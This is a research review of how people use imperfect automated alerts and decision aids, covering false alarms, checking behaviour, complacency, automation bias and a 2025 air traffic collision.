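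The participants seem to have ignored the strength ratings, since they did just as well when the aid gave only a colour. Earning and losing points for their answers also made little difference. According to Bartlett and McCarley, the most plausible explanation is that people move their cutoff in the right direction after seeing the aid's answer, but on average only about half as far as would be ideal. Another account fits the data almost as well, in which each person accepts the aid's answer in some share of disagreements and that share varies widely between people.

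Judging coloured dots is very different from reading a radar screen, and participants had only small sums of points at stake. A more realistic task gave a worse result. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants searched X-ray images of bags for a knife, again with a 93% reliable aid. Their performance was closest to that of someone who tosses a coin whenever they disagree with the aid. This remained true when the researchers changed how common knives were and whether the aid gave its answer before or after the image appeared. Clearer wording from the aid may not be enough to fix this, since Bartlett and McCarley found in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* that changing the format of an aid's messages did not change how much people depended on it.

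People come closer to making the best possible use of an aid when the aid is poor, because they lose little by ignoring it. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's judgements, though by less than they could have, and the 60% aid did not. For a person with a d′ of 2, the best possible use of a 60% aid raises the joint d′ only to 2.06, while a 96% aid could raise it to about 4. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), Bartlett's doctoral thesis, points out that the best strategy with a very poor aid is to ignore it.

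### When the system should decide alone

If a person's overrulings add more errors than they remove, an organisation can do better by letting the system act alone. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between the two by expected value. The method needs the miss rate and the false-alarm rate of each, the base rate, and the costs of the possible outcomes. With base rate b, and counting only the costs of mistakes, automation is the better choice when:

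b × M × (human miss rate − system miss rate) + (1 − b) × F × (human false-alarm rate − system false-alarm rate) > 0

"Human" here means any arrangement in which a person makes the final decision, even if they use the system's alerts. In the dot experiments, the aid alone had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the participants who worked with it, so it was the better choice regardless of which type of error was more serious.

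The decision is harder when human review reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose that reviewing alerts from the system with a PPV of 9% cuts its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% but lowers its hit rate from 99% to 95%. In a million cases, review prevents 8,991 needless responses and causes 40 more misses. With F at 100 and M at 1,000, it saves 899,100 and loses 40,000. The net saving is about 78 for each of the 10,980 alerts, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than that per alert. If a missed event costs more than about 22,500, the extra misses outweigh the saving, and acting without review is better even if review is free.

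Acting on an alert without checking it can also be reasonable when the check would take too long. If a missile will arrive in 30 seconds, a check that needs 40 seconds of radar sweeps will finish too late for any response. Requiring a person to approve every alert without time to examine any of them delays the response without making it more accurate.

The case for full automation depends on error rates measured beforehand, and it weakens wherever those rates may not hold. A human reviewer may notice something the system's designers may not have provided for, such as an exercise under way or a day's alerts all coming from the same patch of coast. Where a single wrong response could kill hundreds of people, an organisation may also care more about the worst outcome than about the average. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. Even in these cases, human review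 is useful only if the reviewer has information that the system lacks and enough time to use it.

### Is it a mistake to watch less?

An operator who trusts a system to raise alerts still has to decide how often to check the raw data while it is silent. Psychologists have long described people who check too seldom as complacent, usually because they missed a failure they could have seen. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. A person with several displays to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even the best schedule of checks will miss some brief events. To show complacency, in their view, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would check and then show that the real operator checked less often.

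A simple case illustrates what such a standard involves. Suppose the system misses m events an hour, each event stays visible until someone looks, and every hour of delay costs D. If each look costs k, the cheapest interval between looks is:

T = √(2k / (mD))

With k at 5, D at 1,000 and one missed event every ten hours, the operator should look about every 19 minutes. If an improved system misses only one event every 40 hours, the operator should look half as often, about every 38 minutes.

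The answer depends on the assumptions used. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated that the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied their model to data from earlier experiments, people with constantly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency.

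Other psychologists think the evidence of complacency is already strong enough. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Onnasch and colleagues cite work by Bailey and Scerbo, and by Molloy and Parasuraman, in which people monitored highly reliable systems poorly. On this view, someone who hardly looks at a display they are supposed to monitor falls short of any sensible standard, so there is no need to calculate the ideal one first. That is persuasive when looking takes little effort and the person has time for it, but less so in a crowded simulation, where looking at one display means neglecting another.

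Onnasch and colleagues' results can support either side. Sixty-five students kept a moving cursor on target, managed fuel tanks and watched four engine gauges. For most of them, an alarm signalled between 11 and 15 of every 16 gauge malfunctions. Students with more reliable alarms spent less time looking at the gauges. On average, they also caught fewer of the malfunctions that the alarm missed (51% with the most reliable alarm, 75% with the least reliable), which taken alone suggests complacency, though the difference was not statistically significant.

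The best alarm missed only one malfunction in 16. Assuming the students responded to every alarm, student and alarm together caught about 97% of malfunctions with the best alarm and 92% with the worst. By the last ten minutes, this joint detection rate did not differ significantly among the groups with alarms. The students with the worst alarm had to watch the gauges as much as people with no alarm, and their control of the cursor got worse while everyone else's improved. For the other groups, looking at the gauges less seems to have been a sensible use of limited attention.

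Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, took up Moray and Inagaki's demand for a standard. Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. The researchers listed the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis and recorded which ones each participant opened. This standard defines a complete check, which may include more readings than the cost rule would justify. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in the main experiment before making its only mistake, so by the cost rule a participant with such an aid might reasonably have skipped some readings. However, the researchers had explicitly told everyone to check.

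By this standard, the participants were hardly complacent, since they opened 93.5% of the necessary readings while the aid was working properly. But when it later gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 people using it followed the advice. Of the 14 people working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong. Counting how often people look, as Moray and Inagaki proposed, would not have identified these eleven as complacent, because they opened the readings but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

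## What do operators do when they can check an alert against raw data?

Under the cost rule, an operator should ignore an alert that is rarely right, act at once on one that is nearly always right, and check the raw data for alerts in between. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, expected people to behave roughly this way and tested the idea in four experiments with 256 students. In the first experiment, participants could not check alarms. In the other three they could, and the researchers varied how long a check took and how much other work participants had.

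### The simulated chemical plant

Participants played a control room operator at a chemical plant and had two tasks. In one, the screen showed how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed, and they worked out the difference in their heads and typed it in to order more. In the other, containers of finished product passed through an automatic quality control, which showed a green light for a good container and a red light, the alarm, for a faulty one. Participants could send a container back for rework or do nothing and let it pass.

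The alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers but also went off for 40% of the good ones. These rates were the same in all five groups, but the share of containers that were faulty ranged from 5% to 81%. As that share increased, the proportion of alarms that were correct (PPV) rose from 0.1 to 0.9, while the proportion of non-alarms that were correct (NPV) fell from 0.98 to 0.41.

Each participant first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after every mistake, and then saw the alarm's true numbers of hits, misses and false alarms. Participants earned two points for each right decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one, whether they passed a faulty container or reworked a good one. They also earned 1.5 points for each correct order, and their points counted towards a cash bonus.

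### Ignoring alarms when there is nothing to check

The 56 participants in the first experiment could only guess whether a particular alarm was right. Those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all of them. Those whose alarms were right 10% of the time were responding to only about 16% of them by the second half of the session. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms.

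Among the 35 participants with a PPV of 0.5 or below, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all of them.

Ignoring every alarm made sense under these rules. With equal penalties and no other information, the best policy is to respond to every alarm when PPV is above 0.5 and to none when it is below. At exactly 0.5, either policy gets half the containers right, but ignoring the alarms leaves more time for orders. The three groups with the lower PPVs did place more orders than the other two.

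Responding to only some alarms gives worse results. Psychologists call it probability matching when people respond to about the same share of alarms as are correct. If 30% of alarms are correct and a person responds to a random 30%, 58% of the decisions will be right (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Ignoring every alarm would give 70%. Participants who mixed their responses when 30% of alarms were correct responded to 47% on average, which would give about 51% if they chose at random. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these participants were reluctant to do nothing about an alarm and compromised.

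James Bliss and colleagues had seen the same habit in 1995, with PPVs of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true, and only about one in ten responded to all alarms or to none. In 2003 Bliss reviewed several of his own experiments and found that up to 52% of participants responded to all alarms or to none when they could not check them, but no more than 12% did so when they could.

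Few real systems have equal penalties for missed events and needless responses. If a missed event were ten times as bad as a needless response, ignoring alarms at a PPV of 0.3 would do a great deal of harm, even though it earned points in the experiment. Where misses are much worse and operators have nothing to check, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already follow such a rule for warnings from their collision avoidance system.

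### Checking almost everything

In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image of the heat distribution inside a container. The image always showed correctly whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which participants could not work on orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Participants checked most of their alarms at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7. Of the 32 people in the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second half of the session, and nobody ignored 90%. People more often responded without looking only at a PPV of 0.9, and most of them still checked some alarms.

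The researchers had expected less checking at both ends of the range, because an alarm that is wrong 90% of the time leaves no more doubt than one that is right 90% of the time. But participants accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container and not a 10% risk of letting a faulty one pass, even though both mistakes lost them the same number of points. As a result, the people with the worst alarms made the best decisions about them, responding correctly to 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1, compared with 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9.

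Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The story about a chemical plant may have made a missed fault feel more dangerous than the points implied. People may also find it easier to accept a mistake made by following a system than one made by ignoring it, whatever the system does.

In the third experiment, 60 participants had to check pressure as well as temperature, so a full check took about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less often at every PPV, but the pattern was the same, and only three people ignored more than 80% of their alarms. With longer checks, the drop in checking was clearer for green lights than for alarms.

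### Did all that checking pay?

The researchers say people are over-checking when they frequently check very unreliable alarms, because this takes time they could spend on other work. The points make it possible to estimate whether this checking was a mistake.

At a PPV of 0.1, every 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, of which four were right. A participant who ignored all of them would make four wrong decisions and end up 16 points worse off, because each wrong decision lost two points instead of earning two. Checking reduced the number of orders participants placed. The three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or below placed about 75 orders per 100 containers in the first experiment and about 61 in the second. The 14 missing orders were worth 21 points, so at a PPV of 0.1 participants gave up about 21 points to save at most 16.

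This calculation is rough because the two experiments used different people and the order counts are averages over three groups. If checking had meant ten fewer orders instead of 14, it would have been worthwhile. The number of orders lost also did not rise in proportion to the time a check took. Participants placed about 59 orders in the third experiment, the same as in the first half of the second experiment, where checks were much shorter.

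The case for checking is much stronger at a PPV of 0.3, where ignoring every alarm would have led to about 14 wrong decisions and a loss of 58 points, far more than 21. By this estimate, over-checking wasted points only when the alarm was almost always wrong, and even then it wasted few.

### Adding another task

In the fourth experiment, another 60 participants also had to replace the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in the right order. Each replacement took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points.

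Participants now acted more in line with the cost rule. Those at a PPV of 0.1 ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. Those at 0.7 mostly responded without checking. The table shows the most common response to an alarm in each experiment.

| PPV | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | Check with an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
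| 0.3 | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.5 | Evenly split | Check | Check | Check |
| 0.7 | Respond | Check | Check | Respond |
| 0.9 | Respond | Respond | Respond | Respond |

Participants still somewhat favoured caution. They checked more alarms at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7, even though the chance of a mistake without checking was 30% in both cases.

The extra task changed behaviour more than the longer check did, perhaps because participants gave more weight to the work they neglected while checking than to how long the check took. If so, a radar operator might patiently check an unreliable alert when the screen is empty but ignore the same alert when following several aircraft. Bliss and Dunn similarly reported in 2000 that busier people ignored more alarms from a system with many false ones. Two other studies that Manzey and colleagues cite found that busier people more often went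 along with aids that were right 60% to 70% of the time.

None of the participants was a trained operator, and the plant was a simplified simulation. Even the group with the fewest alarms got one about every 19 seconds, so checking was a routine part of the job. On a quiet watch, by contrast, an operator may have been doing something else for hours when an alert arrives. Responding took only a couple of mouse clicks, so participants may have been more willing to respond without checking than if they had to launch an aircraft.

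The biggest difference from radar is that the check was always right. A participant who opened the image had no doubt left, whereas a radar operator may watch four sweeps and still be unsure. Manzey and colleagues say they do not know how much doubt a check must remove before people will bother to make it.

### How close do people come to ideal checking?

Schuler's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from 22 publications in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. For every ten percentage points that PPV (the share of alarms that are correct) rose, people acted on alarms without checking about seven points more often and checked them about five points less often. Below a PPV of about 70%, people were more likely to check an alarm than to act on it without checking. Above it, the reverse was true. When the aid was silent, the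 equivalent threshold was an NPV (the share of silences that are correct) of about 60%.

The trend agrees with the cost rule, but the crossing points are uncertain because only three of the publications reported how often people checked alarms, and only two reported how often they checked when there was no alarm. Averages over a whole session also hide how people change. Schuler points out that someone who follows every alarm at first and soon learns to ignore them all can look like someone who mixes the two throughout.

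Schuler therefore worked out the best strategy for an operator who can make a fully informative check, and compared it with what people did over time. In the experiment, 125 participants divided their attention between a tracking task on one display and a search for threats in images on another. An aid indicated whether a threat was present, and its reliability differed between five groups. As participants gained experience, they moved closer to the calculated best strategy, though Schuler says the strategy needs more testing. In related experiments in the dissertation, participants gave up some accuracy in finding threats to focus more on tracking.

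This kind of learning takes time and may lag behind a change in the system. Schuler describes work by Hutchinson and colleagues, who had people classify underwater vessels in a maritime simulation with the help of an aid. At first, people used the aid less than its accuracy justified and were slow to adjust. When the aid's reliability changed partway through, people whose poor aid improved came to use it only gradually, while those whose good aid got worse cut back more sharply.

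### Trust or the odds?

People might ignore an unreliable alarm because they distrust it, or simply because they have noticed that it is usually wrong. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tried to separate the two explanations. Their data appear to come from the same 56 people as the first chemical plant experiment, so the result does not independently confirm that experiment's findings.

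After the practice session, participants estimated how often the alarm had been right and wrong. They slightly underestimated the best alarms and overestimated the worst. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with how often they later responded. Participants also rated their trust in the alarms, but the researchers found no sign that perceived reliability affected behaviour through trust.

Trust ratings were lowest at a PPV of 0.5 and, oddly, higher at 0.1, where nearly every alarm was false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that participants were rating how predictable the alarm was, since a person can plan around an alarm that is nearly always wrong. They also suggest that trust might matter more when people can compare alarms with raw data and learn how the system reaches its decisions. The experiment therefore gives little support for using trust ratings to predict what operators will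 do, but it leaves open whether trust affects how often they check.

The evidence Schuler reviews is mixed on whether telling people how reliable an aid is helps them, as it should if they follow the odds. In an experiment with an aid that distinguished friendly soldiers from enemies, participants who knew its PPV (the share of its alerts that are correct) relied on it more appropriately than those who did not. In a flight simulation, telling people the aid's hit rate and how often it correctly stayed silent did not improve their performance, perhaps because neither figure shows how often an alarm is right.

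### Do false alarms make people watch more during silence?

If operators keep compliance with alarms apart from reliance on silences, false alarms should reduce only their compliance. Researchers disagree about whether this happens.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) found that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Some had no aid, some had a perfect alarm, and the rest had an alarm that was right on 60% of trials. The imperfect alarm's mistakes were all false alarms for one group and all misses for another.

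In the false-alarm group, the alarm never missed a failure, so the students did not need to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent. But their joystick control was poor even before an alarm sounded, and the researchers took this as a sign that the students were watching the gauge anyway. Their average tracking error was 243, compared with 98 to 131 for the groups with no aid and with a perfect alarm. They also took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, while students with a perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Misses did not slow responses to alarms.

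Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as unreliable. They also suggest that students looked at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alarm faster. This seems plausible, since the alarm sounded on 72 of the 80 trials. If so, the students did not doubt the silence and were only starting the next check early. However, the researchers note that the early looks did not make responses faster.

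Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. In their second experiment, the group whose alarms were false 90% of the time checked almost none of its green lights, which were right 98% of the time. People whose green lights were right only 93% of the time checked about 40% of them, even though fewer of their alarms were false. A few misses seem to have worried people more than many false alarms did. In the fourth experiment, which included the extra task, when green lights were right 93% of the time, people checked only about 9% of them.

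The two results may be compatible. Looking at a gauge takes a moment, so a slight doubt could be enough to prompt it, but not enough to prompt an eight-second check. The chemical plant experiments were also not designed to settle the question, because PPV and NPV changed together.

Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, varied the two kinds of error separately. They showed 72 students a blurred picture of nine digits for one second, and an aid indicated whether it contained a 3. The students could answer at once or give up two points for another look. They gained ten points for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. Half thought they were screening for cancer, and the other half thought they were sorting two kinds of tissue.

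In the cancer version, students whose aid gave many false alarms often looked again after both "target" and "no target" messages. Students with the same aid in the tissue version did so much less. False alarms therefore seem to reduce reliance mainly when people think a lot is at stake. Students also looked again more often after "no target" than after "target" when the two messages were equally reliable. Wiczorek and Meyer see this as evidence that people particularly want to avoid missing something, though they do not consider the question settled. If they are right, a surveillance system with many false alerts could take up operators' attention even when it gives no alert, because operators fear missing an aircraft or missile.

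### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers regularly receive alerts that they can check. A conflict alert, for example, uses a sound and a signal on the display to warn them that two aircraft may be getting too close. Researchers still debate how much the cry-wolf effect matters outside the laboratory, and Wickens and colleagues studied the question for false conflict alerts in 2009. A recent accident shows how hard it is to answer from a single case.

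On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) listed controller workload among many safety problems, along with the design of the helicopter routes and the heavy use of visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by eye.

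Wilson (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that one controller was handling both the helicopters and the airport's arrivals and departures. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" ten to fifteen minutes earlier, and traffic increased again about 90 seconds before the collision. Conflict alerts were common at this airport, and they looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Wilson, who led the investigation's work on controllers' performance, described desensitisation as a concern.

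The conditions resembled those in which the students ignored alarms, with frequent alerts and too much other work. But the controller does not seem to have simply ignored this alert. The NTSB (2026) reported that it first came on 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. Flying's *NTSB Cites Multiple Factors Behind Washington Midair Collision* describes recordings of a warning sound and of the controller asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight. The crew said they did. The controller did not warn the jet's crew about the helicopter.

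If the alert prompted that question, the controller did check, but the reassuring answer was probably wrong. Wilson concluded that the controller had expected the crew to have this particular jet in sight, and that the expectation was not valid. Visual separation had worked many times before, which made its failure harder to notice, especially under a heavy workload. In the chemical plant, opening the image always showed whether the alert was correct, but here the controller had less than half a minute, and the quickest source was a crew who could have been looking at a different aircraft.

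## What goes wrong when operators come to depend on alerts?

In the chemical plant experiments, a check took eight seconds or more, so skipping it could make sense. But people also act on wrong alerts when the correct information is on the same screen and readable at a glance. Psychologists call this a commission error. An omission error is missing an event because no alert came.

### Errors with the evidence in plain view

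The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues did much of the early research on these errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to stay aligned with a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed marked points on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid in one corner of the screen, which announced each event and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes, but that the map and gauges were always right.

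The flights included 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it gave an instruction that the map or gauges contradicted. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed an average of 0.18, or 3%. An event counted as missed only if the student pressed no button at all, since even a wrong press counted as noticing it.

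Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The students underestimated the aid. They thought it announced 81% of events on average, but it announced 94%. Those who said they had handed responsibility for the map and gauges over to the aid made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer commission errors they tended to make (−0.44). Skitka's text describes this last relationship in reverse, but the negative correlation is with the students' estimate of the aid's error rate.

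Students with the aid watched the gauges less, but they were no better at the joystick task and found the experiment just as difficult as the others did. Watching less might have been reasonable if it had freed their attention for other work.

In a second experiment, 144 students did similar tasks with the aid, either alone or in pairs. They averaged 1.85 omission errors (31%) and 3.25 commission errors, out of six opportunities for each type, and pairs did no better than individuals. If two partners had each missed 31% of unannounced events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. The partners may have relied on each other to watch the gauges, or the aid may have drawn both away from them at the same moments. The second student in each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a second operator would have other duties.

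### Not looking, not noticing and not believing

An operator who follows a wrong alert may not have looked at the raw data, may have looked without taking it in, or may have noticed the conflict and believed the alert anyway. A faster display would help only with the first of these.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains these errors mainly through attention. While an aid works well, people find that they can look away from the underlying data without anything going wrong, and their other tasks give them a reason to. When they do look, they may not attend to the data closely enough to notice that they contradict the aid. On this account, omission and commission errors are closely related, because both can result from giving the data too little attention.

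There is good evidence that people look at raw data less when they depend on alerts. Students studied by Onnasch and colleagues did so when their alarms were more reliable. However, in a life-support simulation run by Manzey and colleagues, most of the people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to check it. They may not have taken in what the readings meant, but it is also possible that they saw that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and trusted the aid anyway. Records of what they opened cannot settle this. A 1998 flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also suggests that people can look without taking in the evidence. Airline pilots who described their decisions afterwards often remembered seeing expected warning signs that had not been there. An alert may therefore change what operators believe they saw in the raw data.

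To test whether people discount evidence they have noticed, Skitka's group described the conflict to them directly. Seventy students imagined that they were flying a twin-engine aircraft, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 cases, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges.

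On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average score was 0.01. Most students followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. Scores clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so the average hid some differences between people.

Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other information, not because they discount it. The experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It suggests that most people do not favor information from a computer when they are told about the conflict and how reliable each source is. But participants did not have to look for the conflict or notice it, because the description pointed it out, so the experiment cannot show which of those steps failed in the simulated flights.

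Some commission errors may come from a preference for acting over doing nothing. In another scenario, 61 students decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. They tended to believe whichever source showed a problem. On average, they leaned towards the computer by 0.36 when it showed overheating, and towards the gauges by 0.38 when the gauges did. The preference was stronger when students read that an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

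Skitka describes this as a bias, but it can also be sensible caution. Suppose a computer that is right 80% of the time reports that a reactor is overheating, while gauges that are right 90% of the time show nothing wrong. If overheating was as likely as not beforehand and the two sources make independent errors, the chance that the reactor is overheating is 31%. Shutting it down is then better if missing real overheating would be more than 2.25 times as bad as an unnecessary shutdown. If overheating is very rare, the chance is much lower and a shutdown is harder to justify.

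### When the aid mostly makes one kind of mistake

Whether operators are more likely to make omission or commission errors depends partly on whether the aid tends to miss events or raise false alarms. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens linked false alarms to compliance and misses to reliance. Dixon and colleagues later found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, possibly because people notice false alarms so easily.

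Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision*, made false alarms and misses equally noticeable to see whether the difference would disappear. Sixty-eight participants monitored drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. According to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM* (Yamani, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers, one aid was always right and the others were right 70% of the time, including one prone to false alarms and one prone to misses.

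When both kinds of mistake were equally easy to notice, participants still complied more with the aid that was prone to misses and relied more on the silence of the aid that was prone to false alarms. So people can respond to the two kinds of mistake separately, at least under that condition. On real systems, operators usually notice false alerts but may never learn of a miss.

False alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts but affected behaviour differently. According to Yamani, lower trust helped explain why the aid's errors reduced compliance (responding to alerts), but not how they affected reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alert). Operators' ratings of their trust in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they watch while it is silent.

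These results suggest that operators will be least prepared for the mistakes their system rarely makes. They will tend to act on alerts, including the occasional wrong one, if false alerts are rare, and to stay passive when the system misses something if misses are rare. However, Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, and participants who saw so many mistakes had good reason to stay alert.

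### Losing track of the wider picture

Operators who depend on alerts can end up knowing less about what is around them, even when every alert is correct. If software builds the tracks, a radar operator may not remember where each aircraft was a few sweeps ago, and so has nothing to check a surprising alert against.

Shayne Loft and colleagues studied this problem in simulations of submarine track management, in which people use sensor data to work out where nearby vessels are and what they are doing. Loft, Chen and others published three of these experiments in 2017. According to *Training SONAR spatial interpretation using virtual reality*, participants followed several vessels in a detailed 30-minute simulation, using a "waterfall" display that plots the direction of each sound against time. Some had software that drew lines on the display to help them interpret the vessels' movements,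 but they still made the decisions themselves.

Software that stayed on throughout reduced participants' workload and improved their performance on the tasks it supported. But it also reduced their situation awareness (their knowledge of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next), and they did worse on an unsupported task that required similar information. The benefits varied with the design of the experiment, and the software did not always improve judgements of how close another vessel would come. When the researchers withdrew the software, participants did not perform significantly worse than people who had worked without it.

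Monica Tatasciore, Loft and others reported in 2020 that software that recommended decisions improved performance more than software that only helped gather and analyse information. It also reduced workload, and it did not reduce situation awareness any further than the simpler software did. Participants could again take over manually, both when they knew the software had been switched off and when it gave them wrong advice.

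These results partly conflict with a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three other researchers of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. They found that as software did more of the work, people generally performed better and had less to do while it was working properly. But their situation awareness was worse, and so was their performance when the software failed. These disadvantages were most likely to appear when software went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

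In the submarine experiments, by contrast, awareness was already worse when the software only analysed information, and it fell no further when the software also recommended decisions. Manual performance did not suffer after the software was withdrawn. Both sets of results show that automation can improve routine performance while reducing awareness.

The experiments were short, which may explain some of the disagreement. Participants in the submarine simulation had only recently learned to do the task by hand, so they had little time to forget how. These experiments provide little evidence about operators who have hardly read raw data for years. The 18 experiments in the meta-analysis also covered different tasks and kinds of failure, so its overall pattern may not apply to track management.

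For alerts, the earlier loss of awareness matters more than the disagreement about manual performance. Software that detects targets and builds tracks does much of the analysis before it issues any alert. If the submarine results apply to radar, an operator may lose some awareness of the wider situation even if the software never recommends a response.

### Does expertise protect operators?

Professional experience does not seem to prevent these errors. In the 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots missed some failures that the automation did not report, and shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. Skitka reports that a related study of pilots in two-person crews also found automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from their wider review that both novices and experts make these errors.

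Results from army cadets are more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Everyone tried to identify aircraft in ten images as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails, and had seven or ten seconds for each image.

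After most of their answers, participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right, and described its source as either thoroughly tested and trained or still being tested.

The main results come from the easier images, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer. Across all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. For trials with wrong advice only, a statistical model that adjusted for several differences between the groups predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

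Participants in this experiment always judged the image before seeing any advice, so those who followed wrong advice had already looked at the evidence. Some had judged the image correctly and then switched to the wrong answer. This suggests that people discount what they have seen more often than the engine scenario implied, at least when they have only a few seconds to look.

The public's higher rate may reflect uncertainty as well as bias. They had good reason to take advice, because in the practice round they identified only 52% of aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, while the cadets identified 77%. But the gap between the groups remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, so skill at this task probably does not explain all of it.

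Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the source had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For the public, the rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group responded very differently to AI and human advice.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm. They reported that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concluded that people rejected good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. These figures are probably too high, because they seem to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant changed their answer to match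 it. They say they considered only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (44% of 1,180).

The cadets' better results could come from their military training, their greater knowledge of AI or the way the groups were selected. Cadets volunteered in 2025 for a little course credit, while the researchers had surveyed the public in 2022. The cadets were also students with little experience of operational surveillance.

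Together, the studies suggest that training may help people stick to a correct judgement they have already made. They are much weaker evidence that expertise makes operators look at the raw data unprompted. The cadet study did not test omission errors, because participants had no chance to catch an event the aid had missed.

### Are the errors worth it?

A defender of alerts could argue that these errors are acceptable because the system helps more often than it harms. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall than students without it. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Skitka did not report the unaided students' score on the six events with wrong instructions, so the table gives their total minus the other two rows.

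| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

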